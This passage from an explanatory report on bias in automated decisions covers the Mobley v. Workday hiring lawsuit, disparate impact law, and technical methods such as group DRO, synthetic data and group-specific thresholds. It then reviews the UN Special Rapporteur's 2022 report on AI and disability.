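Workday argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reports, but dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the order much less significant than press coverage suggested. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country had already ruled that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under this law, so a higher court may still disagree with Lin. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, reasoning that this would not end the case sooner (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026)).

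In May, a magistrate judge decided what evidence Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the plaintiffs could not get Workday's bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. The plaintiffs also could not get the applicant records of Workday's customers, because the judge found that Workday did not control those records, even though some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them. Workday did have to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

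The ruling on bias tests may have effects well beyond this case. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but the plaintiffs cannot check the results. Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm defends employers, advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests to get the same protection. If companies follow that advice, some of the best evidence about deployed hiring software may never become public.

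On 22 June, Lin ruled on the plaintiffs' latest complaint. She allowed the claims under California law, even for applicants who live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also allowed a claim that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

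Workday called the claims false. It said in a statement that its tools make no hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if that is true, it does not answer the claim about proxies, because a break in employment can count as a job qualification and also reveal an illness.

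### What nobody has yet proved

By September 2026, the plaintiffs had asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Lin will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027.

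Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people. Its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them. Two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. These are fair objections to treating everyone's case alike, since one feature could be biased even if another is not.

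Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This would be evidence against a claim that the software rejects every older applicant, but much weaker evidence against a moderate bias, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. If the features cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 6% to 4%, for example, nearly all employers in both groups would still reject or ignore the applicant.

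The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. No court has found that Workday's tools scored Mobley, that their scores differ by race, age or disability, or that biased training data would explain any difference. Even if the plaintiffs win, the role of training data might remain unresolved, because they have to show that using the tools caused a disparity, but not why.

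### How American law treats disparate impact

The doctrine comes from the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The court ruled them unlawful regardless of the company's intentions. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

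In a Title VII case, the worker must first identify a specific practice and show that it causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative that does less harm. In age discrimination cases, employers only need to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

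As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a practice as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Whether GPT-3.5's 2.12-point gap would count depends on what share of applicants the employer invites. If it invited 50% of applicants with white-sounding names and 47.88% of the others, the ratio would be 96%, well above the limit. If it invited 10% and 7.88%, the ratio would be 79%, just below the limit.

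Federal enforcement of the doctrine has since largely stopped. On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted the guidance on applying the doctrine to AI that it had cited in support of Mobley. In September 2025 it told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

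According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to hire by race, because balanced numbers are the safest protection against a lawsuit. This is a real risk. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because almost no Black firefighters had done well enough to be promoted, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled against the city for doing so. The models that favour Black-sounding names on identical applications may be an example of the same problem, if their developers overcorrected. An employer who used one could face disparate-treatment claims from white applicants.

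Defenders of the doctrine reply that the law does not require balanced numbers. An employer can keep a practice that causes a disparity if the job makes it necessary, and the 1991 law forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex. An employer with a biased screening tool therefore has to change what the tool measures, as the researchers did with the health-care score, instead of adding points for one group. AARP, which represents older Americans, has filed a brief defending the doctrine in the Workday case (Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

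The defenders have the better argument about software. A model has no intentions, and its vendor may not know that it disadvantages anyone, so a law that covered only deliberate discrimination would miss most of the problems described here. In Mobley's case, for example, Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people like Mobley can still sue, and some states, including California, have similar laws. But private plaintiffs have to fight in court for records that the EEOC can demand from employers when it investigates a complaint. More than three years after Mobley sued, he still lacked the data on applicants' ages needed to test his largest claim.

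## Whether changing the data or the training closes the gap

A developer with records of people's groups and outcomes can measure a gap and try to close it, which Mobley's lawyers could not do. The options include adding data, reweighting it, generating artificial examples, hiding group membership from the model and adjusting scores after training. None of these methods fixes a bad label, such as the one behind the health-care score, and studies of them mostly treat the recorded outcomes as correct.

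### Adding data from elsewhere

The learning curves described earlier assume that new examples come from the same population as the old ones. But a hospital has often used all its own records already, so any extra data have to come from other hospitals. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding such data, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested it on 400 others from that hospital. They then added 1,000 patients from a second hospital to the training data, retrained the model and tested it again.

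At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy rose for white patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients, even when the extra records came from the same hospital. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. "Other" patients made up 5% of the first hospital's records, so a test of 400 patients would include about 20 of them, and a single extra mistake would lower the accuracy for this group by five percentage points.

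Overall accuracy was a poor guide to these effects. In a second collection, from a Boston hospital, adding urgent-care patients to a model for emergency patients lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for Black patients but only 0.1 points overall.

The obvious ways of choosing a source did not help. The researchers considered the hospital with the largest share of patients from the group in question, the one with the most such patients, and the one whose patients most resembled those in the test. None of these reliably predicted whether the group's accuracy would improve. A better predictor was the "mean discrepancy":

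discrepancy = |share of the group that the model flags − share that has the outcome|

Suppose 10% of a hospital's Black patients die, but a model predicts death for 18% of them. At least 8% of its predictions for Black patients must be wrong, so its accuracy for them cannot exceed 92%. Now suppose that 25% of Black patients die at a second hospital, which treats sicker patients. Adding the second hospital's records gives the model more examples to learn from, but it may also make the model predict more deaths at the first hospital. Whether accuracy there rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

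Tan, Shen and Chen therefore recommend choosing the source that most reduces the group's discrepancy. Discrepancy and accuracy are partly linked by definition, since the error rate cannot be lower than the discrepancy. The rule also takes work to apply, because a hospital needs the true outcomes of some of its own patients from the group and has to train a new model with each candidate source.

The researchers also tried calibrating the scores after training with isotonic regression. Using patients kept out of training, this method fits a curve that maps each score to an outcome rate and never falls as scores rise. If only 20% of the patients who scored about 0.3 had the outcome, the curve changes 0.3 to 0.2. This can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it cannot move a patient above someone who originally scored higher.

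The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median or worst source.

| Source added | Black | Black, calibrated | Other | Other, calibrated | White | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

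The researchers conclude that careful selection plus calibration generally works best. With the best source, that was true for white and "Other" patients, but Black patients did slightly better without calibration. With the worst source, calibration made results worse for Black and "Other" patients. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the calibration curve to only 200 patients, few of whom would have belonged to the smaller groups. These patients also came from the same mix of hospitals as the training data, so calibrating on them could not correct for a badly chosen source. The researchers also identified the "best" source from the test results, and a hospital choosing in advance would probably do less well.

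### Reweighting and training for the worst-off group

A developer who cannot get more data can copy the existing examples from a small group to make them count for more. The developer can also divide each example's weight by the size of its group, so that every group contributes equally to the average loss. Neither method adds information, and the model may memorise the small group's few examples. In Amsterdam's welfare model, reweighting balanced errors on old applications but not on new ones.

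Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) ignores the average and minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and L_g(θ) is the model's average loss on the training examples from group g. Suppose 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. One model has an error rate of 2% on A and 20% on B, and another has 6% on A and 10% on B. The first has the lower average error (3.8% against 6.4%), but group DRO would choose the second because its error on the worse-off group is lower (10% against 20%).

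The training program gives each group a weight. At every step, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Training requires a group label for every example, but using the finished model does not.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the groups were the four combinations of hair colour and sex. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by treating a man's face as a sign of dark hair. These are the accuracies on new photographs:

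| Training conditions | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large numbers in the model | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Training stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Under standard settings, group DRO made no difference to accuracy on the worst group. The model was large enough to memorise every training photograph, so its training loss was close to zero for all four groups, which left group DRO almost nothing to minimise. Once the researchers prevented memorisation, group DRO more than doubled accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by two to three percentage points. In a language task, it raised the worst group's accuracy by almost 12 points and lowered the average by 1.4.

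Later results are much less encouraging. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods on seven image collections and tuned ordinary training as carefully as the bias-mitigation methods. Group DRO improved results for both groups in one collection and worsened them for both in five. Resampling the data improved results for both groups in two collections, but in two others it helped the better-off group and harmed the worse-off one.

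The most successful method, RandAugment, makes random changes to the training pictures, such as rotating them or altering their colours, and was not designed to reduce bias. It improved results for both groups in all seven collections, but narrowed the average gap between the groups in only two. Whether that is a success depends on whether the aim is to help the worse-off group or to make the groups equal.

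The two studies probably disagree because they tested different kinds of gap. Sagawa and colleagues used tasks where the model could rely on a misleading shortcut, such as inferring hair colour from sex. Tan, Hu and Zhang suspect that such shortcuts are easier to remove than the subtler differences between social groups.

Group DRO also cannot remove errors that come from noise. If one group's images are blurred, Group DRO will keep raising that group's weight, which can make the model worse for everyone else without helping the group much. On small data sets, nearly all the weight can end up on a single difficult group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) adds a penalty meant to prevent this by pulling the weights back towards equality.

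### Synthetic examples

Developers can also use a generative model to make artificial examples of a group that is scarce in the training data. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, did this for chest CT scans, which consist of many cross-sectional images called slices. They adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce slices for a given sex, age group and COVID-19 diagnosis. They made 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each of the 20 combinations, and used them to help train models to detect COVID-19.

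The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient for ten groups defined by sex and age. A coefficient of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Training data | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.852 | 0.33 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, mixed | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, followed by 585 real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |

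Mixing in synthetic slices helped when real ones were plentiful. The researchers say it did harm when real slices were scarce, but the table does not establish this. They compared the model in the third row with models that had far more real data, not with one trained on the same 500 real slices alone, so the synthetic slices may have helped there too.

The order of training made a large difference. In the third row, synthetic slices outnumbered real ones 80 to 1 throughout training, so the real ones could do little to correct flaws in the synthetic ones. In the fourth row, the model trained on the synthetic slices first, then made smaller adjustments using only real ones. Synthetic slices that copied the real data's uneven mix of ages and sexes gave worse results than the balanced set, no matter how many real slices followed.

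The result in the fourth row depended on far more than a few hundred real images, because the generator had learned from 62,829 real slices. A hospital with only 585 could not have built it. The study's description of its data also implies that the researchers tested the models on slices the generator had learned from, which could have inflated the results. Finally, the generator may not have produced patients of the requested ages. A separate model's estimates of the synthetic patients' age groups matched the requested groups only about a third of the time, while guessing among the five groups would match a fifth of the time.

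To make up for the shortage of good science answers by English learners, Wang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite high-scoring answers by fluent pupils in the style of real answers by English learners. A second model discarded the results that looked artificial. To simulate a shortage, the researchers trained their marking software on only 1% of the training answers, plus 20 extra high-scoring answers from English learners. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the software widened the gap in high scores between fluent pupils and English learners.

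| Exam question | No extra answers | 20 real answers | 20 copies | 20 paraphrases | 20 synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

Adding synthetic answers to the training data reduced the amount by which the marking software widened the gap on four of the five questions, and hardly affected overall accuracy. Copies and paraphrases reduced it much less, presumably because they repeated the few answers the software already had. The results varied a lot between training runs, so they don't show that synthetic answers are better than real ones. The software had widened the gap in the human marks by only 3% to 9%, and removing that increase leaves the original gap, whether it comes from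 what pupils know or from how people mark their answers.

### Removing information about group membership

The simplest remedy, deleting the column for sex or race, often fails because other columns can act as proxies for it. Suppose a trait is 1.5 times as common among women as among men. If half of all applicants are women, an applicant with that trait has a 60% chance of being a woman. An applicant with ten independent traits of this kind has a 98% chance (odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites several works that found deleting the column ineffective against bias.

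Models can learn group membership even when they aren't given it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays without giving them the patients' sex. They then tested whether other models could predict a patient's sex from the first models' internal representations. The best did so almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98.

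Some developers therefore try to make the representations themselves identical across groups, so that they have the same overall distribution in each. Parikh and colleagues use a result from earlier work to show that this must cause errors if base rates differ. A decision that depends only on such a representation flags the same share of both groups. Call that share q, and let π_A and π_B be the base rates. The error rate is then at least |π_A − q| in group A and |π_B − q| in group B, for the same reason that a mean discrepancy limits accuracy. Adding the two gives

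error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

If 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, a model that flags the same share of each group must have error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 20 percentage points. If it flags 20% of each group, it misses at least a third of the sick people in A and wrongly flags at least a tenth of everyone in B. If it flags 30% of each, it could be perfect for A, but at least 20% of its answers for B would be wrong.

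A less drastic method makes representations identical only among people with the same true outcome. Sick people in A then look like sick people in B, and healthy people look like healthy people, but one group can still have more sick people. This leads to equal error rates. Parikh and colleagues tested both methods on seven prediction tasks, after removing half of the positive cases from one group to enlarge the difference in base rates. These are the results for four of the tasks:

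| Task | AUC: ordinary training | AUC: identical overall | AUC: identical within outcomes | Error-rate gap: ordinary training | Error-rate gap: identical overall | Error-rate gap: identical within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census records | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| American incomes | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS records | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
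| Fluid in the lungs, on X-rays | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Making representations identical overall widened the gap in error rates in four of the seven tasks, but narrowed it in the COMPAS records and both X-ray tasks. The narrowing does not contradict the proof, which sets a minimum for the total error but does not imply that the gap will be larger than under ordinary training. Every method also left some trace of group membership. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from such methods because the removal was incomplete.

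Making the groups' representations identical among people with the same outcome gave better results, but it has drawbacks. It generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, as the dispute over COMPAS suggests. It can also hide real medical differences. If the sick people in one group tend to be more severely ill, it makes them look like the milder cases in the other group. The method depends on accurate labels too, because it sorts people by their recorded outcome.

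### A separate threshold for each group

A developer can also keep the same model and set a different threshold for each group. Suppose a model tends to give sick people in group B lower scores than sick people in group A. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses 10% of the sick people in A and 30% of those in B, and it wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people in A and 5% of those in B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 might reduce its false negative rate to 10%, the same as A's, but raise its false positive rate to 15%, compared with A's 10%.

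Using a separate threshold for each group changes which errors people suffer, but it doesn't make the scores more informative. If the model is worse at telling sick people from healthy ones in group B than in group A, there may be no threshold that gives group B error rates as low as group A's.

In the test of the Police National Database search, a stricter threshold for Black people could have given them the same rate of wrong candidates as white people, but it would have left most of the large difference between Black women and Black men. To use thresholds based on both race and sex, the police would have to classify every face by race and sex before searching.

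The legal objection is that two people with the same score could get different decisions because of their race or sex, which could be disparate treatment in the United States. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) says that a system that deliberately favours a disadvantaged group is likely to be illegal there, given the rulings against affirmative action in university admissions, but easier to justify in the European Union.

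European law also limits the use of separate thresholds. Direct discrimination does not require intent, as *It's complicated* (2025) points out, so good motives are no defence. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that an organisation can justify direct discrimination only in a few narrow situations that the law defines. One of these, according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), covers measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. An organisation with separate thresholds would have to show that they are such a measure.

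The objection is weaker if the same score means different things in different groups, as with the health-care score, because a single threshold then already treats equally sick people differently. Even there, changing the label was the better remedy, because it made the scores more accurate and did not require knowing anyone's race when making a decision. Reweighting and group DRO don't require this either, because they use group membership only during training.

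### The privacy cost of testing for bias

To measure a gap or test a remedy, a developer needs to know which group each person belongs to, but many organisations have never asked. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives the example of a bank that wants to check its loan assessment system for bias. The system uses facts such as applicants' occupation and savings, but unless the bank also knows their ethnicity, it cannot compare error rates across ethnic groups.

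According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), an employer generally cannot get around the EU's restrictions on sensitive data by asking job applicants for consent, because applicants may not feel free to refuse. The paper proposes having a trusted third party collect the data instead, combined with multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result, such as the rejection rate for each ethnic group, without showing one another their individual records.

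An exception in the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper explains that they may do so only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the exception, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The earlier version also required developers to delete the data once they had corrected the bias, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes.

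In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the strict-necessity test and clearly limiting the exception's scope, the National Law Review reports. The digital rights network EDRi still thinks the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026). Its concern is reasonable, given the harm that a leak or misuse of such data can do.

Synthetic data can replace real data in some tests, but not reliably. Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic CT slices to estimate how well a model worked for each group. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real test slices, the synthetic estimates had less than half the error of estimates from the small real test. For larger groups, they had about two and a half times the error. The method doesn't avoid the privacy problem, since the generator had to be trained on real patients' scans labelled with their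 sex, age and diagnosis.

Testing a system for bias intrudes most on the privacy of small groups. If a system's error rate is about 10%, testing it on 100 people from a group gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, and testing it on 1,000 gives about two. These margins are about the same whatever the group's size, so a precise test needs sensitive data on a much larger share of a small group than of a large one. If a group makes up 1% of job applicants, an employer would have to ask roughly 100,000 applicants for their ethnicity or health to find 1,000 members of it.

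## The UN Special Rapporteur's 2022 report on AI and disability

Testing a system for bias against disabled people is especially hard because disability covers many conditions, some very rare, and many organisations have never asked people about any of them. In *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2021), Gerard Quinn, then the UN Special Rapporteur on that subject, examined how automated decisions can discriminate against disabled people and named unrepresentative data as one cause. He also argued that such decisions often bypass reasonable accommodation, meaning an individual adjustment that lets a disabled person take part on an equal basis, such as extra time in a test.

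### What a Special Rapporteur can do

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on one subject or country. Rapporteurs serve at most six years and do not represent their governments, according to the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Special Procedures*. They can study a problem, consult experts, write to governments about alleged violations and recommend changes. The Samoa Ombudsman (2022) adds that they are unpaid and visit a country only at its government's invitation.

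Special rapporteurs' recommendations are not binding. The UN Human Rights Council's *Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2014) created the disability post, and the Council renewed it without a vote in July 2020. The draft of the renewal, *Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2020), called on governments only to *consider* carrying out the recommendations. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is a binding treaty that obliges the countries that have joined it to eliminate discrimination, including by private companies. Quinn's report is his interpretation of what that treaty requires of people who build and use AI.

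Quinn sent a questionnaire to governments, human rights institutions, UN agencies, businesses, disabled people and the organisations that represent them. OHCHR's *Call for inputs* asked for answers in English by 3 November 2021. Quinn received 35 contributions, completed the report by 28 December and presented it to the Council on 14 March 2022. The pandemic had kept him from visiting any country in 2020 or 2021, so he relied on the contributions and published research. The 35 voluntary contributions can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how common each is.

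### How automated decisions can exclude disabled people

Quinn starts with hiring software that derives a profile of a "standard" good employee from an employer's records of past staff. Those records may include few disabled people, and if recruiters unfairly rejected disabled applicants, the labels are biased too.

Quinn treats both as faults in the data, but adding more records from the same employer would not correct the labels. The extra records could even worsen discrimination by helping the model recognise signs of disability.

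Other examples have little to do with who is in the data. Some employers judge applicants' skill by how long they take to finish an online test. This can be a poor measure for blind applicants who use a screen reader, which reads text aloud, because they may need longer, especially if the test site works badly with it.

Quinn also cites research in which lenders' models associated correct capitalisation in loan applications with creditworthiness. He warns that this could lower disabled people's scores for reasons unrelated to whether they would repay. Someone with dyslexia might be affected, for instance. He does not name a lender that refused a disabled applicant for this reason, so the example shows only how the harm could happen.

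Software that analyses faces may work badly for people with Down's syndrome, achondroplasia (a form of dwarfism) or a cleft lip. Software that reads emotions may misinterpret people who are autistic or have had a stroke. Some interview software scores eye contact or vocal enthusiasm. Quinn says developers of video screening tools typically don't include disabled people in their tests. He takes much of his list of conditions from a 2019 "research roadmap" by Anhong Guo and colleagues, which is a guide to what researchers should test but does not establish how often commercial products fail.

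More photographs of people with facial differences could help software recognise their faces. Quinn also describes software that judges from a face whether somebody is trustworthy. More photographs would not fix this software, because a face is poor evidence of anyone's trustworthiness.

Quinn describes AI as a gatekeeper for welfare benefits and warns that biased data or algorithms can restrict who is eligible. Many disabled people live in poverty, so a wrongful refusal can do great harm. His most concrete case comes from Austria, where a tool used by the public employment agency gave disabled job seekers lower scores, and the agency then gave them less help. Austria's ombudsman told him that the agency had suspended the tool pending a court decision. The tool had data on job seekers' disabilities and lowered their scores because of it, so missing data does not explain this case.

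Human supervision may not catch such mistakes. Quinn contrasts automated border gates, which an officer watches on camera, with decisions where the person nominally in charge accepts the software's output without question. An officer can see a traveller stuck at a gate, but an official who sees only a score may have no sign that anything is wrong.

### Secrecy

People cannot easily challenge discrimination they cannot detect. Quinn points out that companies conceal how their systems work to protect intellectual property, and that some models are too complex for anyone to follow. Organisations also delete personal data, or never compile it, because of privacy concerns. Publishing the code would not make up for the missing data, because an auditor also needs to know which applicants were disabled.

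Some trade agreements make disclosure harder by requiring countries to keep the workings of imported digital products confidential. Quinn argues that the Convention gives governments room to change this. He relies on an article that bars intellectual property law from unreasonably obstructing disabled people's access to cultural materials, and suggests that its logic extends beyond culture. That is a stretch, since hiring software is not cultural material. The duty to eliminate discrimination by private companies seems a firmer basis for requiring disclosure.

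### The four causes

Quinn concludes that the harms have four causes in the way developers build AI:

- poor or unrepresentative data;
- a lack of transparency, which makes discrimination nearly impossible to reveal;
- the "short-circuiting" of reasonable accommodation;
- a lack of effective remedies.

The Special Rapporteur calls the data problem "almost bound to lead to discrimination". This is too strong, since in the experiments on sex and race described earlier, leaving a group out of the training data sometimes did great harm and sometimes very little. Leaving out people with rare conditions could do more harm if their faces or speech differ more from everyone else's.

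A lack of transparency or remedies can allow a disparity to continue for years, though it does not create one. Bypassing reasonable accommodation is a separate wrong, because the Convention counts denying an accommodation as discrimination even if the system's error rate is equally low for every group.

Quinn's list omits badly chosen labels and proxies, unless he means "poor" data to include them. Yet timed tests and capital letters are both bad proxies, and a company that responded only by collecting more data would leave them in place.

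### What Quinn recommends

Quinn encourages governments to consider a moratorium on selling and using the AI systems most likely to discriminate until there are adequate safeguards. The moratorium might cover facial and emotion recognition. He wants disability organisations to help audit these systems before deployment. He also wants public bodies to buy only AI systems that comply with human rights. This could be one of his more effective proposals, since a large buyer can demand test results that a rejected applicant would struggle to obtain.

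The Special Rapporteur asks businesses to assess how every new AI tool affects disabled people's rights, explain how their systems work and offer accessible ways to get redress. He also asks them to make their data much more representative of the diversity of disability, consult disabled people from the start and hire disabled developers.

A company could consult a well-known disability organisation and still hear little from the people its software affects. In *Inputs* (2021), a submission to Quinn, the Center for Democracy & Technology and three American disability groups wrote that the leaders of disability organisations often are not disabled or know little about people who face several kinds of discrimination. People without ties to a large institution have little influence.

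Quinn also suggests letting a certain percentage of *all* job candidates go through a parallel hiring process without algorithms. If many of these candidates were not disabled, taking this route would not reveal that someone was. An employer that also assigned some candidates to it at random could hire people the software would have rejected and see how well they do in the job. Their records would reduce the selective-labels problem, unlike more records of people the software chose.

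### Can a data set represent disability?

According to Quinn, AI developers commonly believe that more representative data will remove bias. He replies that disability is more fluid and varied than a characteristic such as age, so a training set that fully represents its diversity is "challenging, but not impossible" to build.

This seems too optimistic. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 examples of people with each of 20 conditions, and each condition affects one person in 1,000. A random sample would need about a million people. But some people have two of the conditions, and there are 190 possible pairs. If the conditions are independent, each pair affects one person in a million, so getting 1,000 examples of each pair would take a sample of about a billion people. Real conditions often occur together, which makes some pairs more common, but they also vary in severity, and people with the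 same condition use different equipment.

Treating disabled people as a single group can hide a shortage of training data. In the earlier learning-curve example, a group with 10,000 training examples had an error rate of 7%. If those examples are split evenly among 100 conditions that the model has to learn separately, it has only 100 examples of each and an error rate of 25%.

Instead of relying on random samples, a developer could recruit people with a particular condition with help from disability organisations. A few hundred recordings might greatly improve speech recognition for people with one kind of speech impairment. Quinn's claim is therefore reasonable for a particular task and a known set of conditions, but much less convincing for a data set that represents all of disability. Even he says that "fixes" for bias require understanding both the system's data and how it makes its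 decisions.

### Why better statistics cannot replace accommodation

Quinn's argument from reasonable accommodation is stronger, because it would hold even if the data were perfect. He cites the UN committee that monitors the Convention, which describes accommodation as an individual process that requires considering a person's circumstances in detail, whereas a model estimates what usually happens to people with similar records.

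Suppose an employer has records of 100 past employees with the same condition. Twenty of them had a suitable adjustment, such as software that worked with a screen reader, and 18 of those 20 did the job well. The other 80 had no adjustment, and 32 of them did the job well. Since 50 of the 100 succeeded, a model without data on the adjustments will estimate a 50% chance of success for a new applicant with this condition. Ten times as many records with the same proportions would produce the same estimate.

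The 50% success rate accurately describes the past, but it is the wrong figure for deciding whether to hire the applicant because it mostly reflects how people managed without an adjustment that the employer should have provided. With an adjustment, 90% succeeded.

The employer could record adjustments and train the model to predict an applicant's chance of success with one. This would be an improvement, but the 90% might still be misleading, because the employees who got an adjustment may have differed from the others in other ways. The records would also contain nothing about adjustments that nobody had tried. And if the usual adjustment works for nine applicants in ten, the tenth is still entitled to have the employer consider a different one.

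The same reasoning applies to the hiring test. A model trained on data from many screen-reader users might learn to allow fairly for their slower times. But an applicant who needs an accessible test and doesn't get one has not had an equal chance to show what they can do, even if the model estimates their ability correctly. The employer has to make the test accessible before using the results to judge applicants.

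Quinn says the duty may have an "anticipatory dimension" when employers can foresee that a tool will cause problems for disabled people. A company could offer an untimed version of a test from the start, so that many applicants wouldn't need to ask for one. But it cannot predict what every applicant will need, so someone must have the authority to make further changes.

The duty requires a long assessment only of applicants who need an adjustment, and the Convention does not require adjustments that impose a disproportionate burden. These limits address the objection that large employers use software because they cannot consider thousands of applicants individually.

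A harder problem is that applicants have to reveal a disability to ask for an adjustment. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that employees who do so may face stigma or worse working conditions. Offering everyone alternatives without asking why would reduce this risk, but not remove it for people with unusual needs.

The same organisation argued in 2021 that hiring tools could not consider every adjustment an applicant might need. That was a fair criticism of software that tests and scores everyone the same way. A language model can now discuss an applicant's needs and suggest adjustments, though the suggestions are useful only if the employer acts on them. Quinn hoped for something similar when he proposed using AI to flag when someone needs accommodation.

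### Few complaints

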